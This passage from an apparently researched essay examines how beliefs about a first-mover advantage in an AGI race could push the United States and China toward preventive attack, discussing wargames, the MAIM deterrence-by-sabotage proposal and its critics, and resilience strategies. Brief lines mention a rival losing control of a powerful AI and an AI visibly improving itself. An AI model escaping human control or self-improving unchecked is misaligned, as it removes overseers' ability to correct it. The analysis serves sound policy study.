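These calculations will affect a government only if it believes them. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to adopt it widely. But he argues that decision-makers' beliefs about such things matter more for deterrence than the facts do.

The exercises run by Predd and colleagues suggest how those beliefs might affect advice to an American president. In six runs of the same scenario, participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company that claimed to have already reached AGI asked for government support. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views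 of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

Other participants worried more about AI safety and were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The exercises can't show that beliefs about the prize caused these preferences. Someone who already distrusts China, for example, might be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to want a tough response. But participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage, which suggests they thought the government's response should depend on the answer.

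American leaders often describe the prize as large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump also insisted that the United States was ahead and would stay there. A president with that belief has little reason to attack, but the belief could become dangerous if China suddenly appeared to be overtaking the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence.

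The United States would struggle to persuade China that the prize is small, because a country in the lead has a reason to say this to avoid an attack, whether or not it is true. China would probably pay more attention to what the United States does than to what it says, and US export controls and heavy spending on data centres suggest that Washington expects a lead to be valuable.

Rendall and colleagues add that states can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make them careless about safety but would reduce the risk of preventive war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear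 war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

RAND's paper *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is.

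Misleading reports could make matters worse by leading Chinese officials to overestimate how close American strategists are to recommending an attack. In September 2026, an AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described a CNAS report as suggesting strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. CNAS's own description of the report emphasises how to compete and, where possible, cooperate with China as AGI develops.

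### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race assumes that the prize is very large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable a rival's AI project before it gives the rival a "strategic monopoly". The expected result is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a standoff in which no state makes an all-out bid for superintelligence because each expects the others to sabotage it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the methods as cyberattacks on data centres and possibly missile or bomb attacks on the chips and power supplies needed for training.

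The threat is credible only if states would rather risk a war than let a rival succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they would, comparing a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If a follower could expect to copy the technology within months and remain protected by its nuclear weapons, it would have much less reason to carry out the threat, and the leader would have less reason to believe it.

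But part of the argument doesn't depend on the prize. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also say that a state's survival is at risk if its rival *loses* control of a powerful AI. A government that believed this would want to stop the project even if the rival had nothing to gain from it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes a case in which an American project outpaces China's but doesn't achieve superintelligence or a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. A state that tries to win a large prize can therefore provoke its rival even if the prize turns out to be small.

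Katzke and Futerman, writing before the MAIM proposal appeared, start from the same assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but conclude that states should prefer slow, cooperative development. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence would give its rivals a rational motive to attack. Because both sides would want to avoid using nuclear weapons, a rival might hope to keep the war limited by destroying just enough data centres and chip factories to remove the leader's advantage.

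The rival would accept less risk to prevent a smaller loss. In the earlier nuclear deterrence example, a state defending its independence would accept a 47% risk of nuclear war. If it expected only a temporary loss of business and influence, worth 50 on the same scale, it would accept a risk of less than 5%. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore much stronger against racing for a permanent advantage than against ordinary commercial competition.

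Mazarr rejects MAIM mainly on practical grounds. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of targets that make up the other's AI industry. Neither could be sure how advanced the other's AI was, and there would be no obvious point at which to attack. A state that waited for better evidence might wait too long, because a rival that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. MAIM would therefore encourage states to act early on poor information, which Mazarr thinks would make the standoff highly unstable.

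These objections apply less to covert sabotage, which might need to hit only a few targets. They also don't depend on the prize being small. Mazarr argues separately that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will offer absolute dominance. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled makes the assumption of gradual change somewhat less safe, though a doubled pace is still far from a sudden leap.

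Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would improve its intelligence about the other and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Both would harden and disperse their data centres and make the rest of society more resilient. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

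Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also emphasises resilience. It would make the AI industry harder to disable and prepare American forces to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. An attack on a resilient industry would be less likely to succeed, and better defences would give the United States less to fear from coming second. The strategy could therefore weaken both sides' motives for attack even if nobody knew how large the prize was.

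Hardening data centres costs money and can slow AI development. Mueller notes that the more a state values getting AGI first, the more it will object to security measures that delay its own progress. States that expect a huge prize may therefore protect their data centres least when their rivals have the strongest reasons to attack them.
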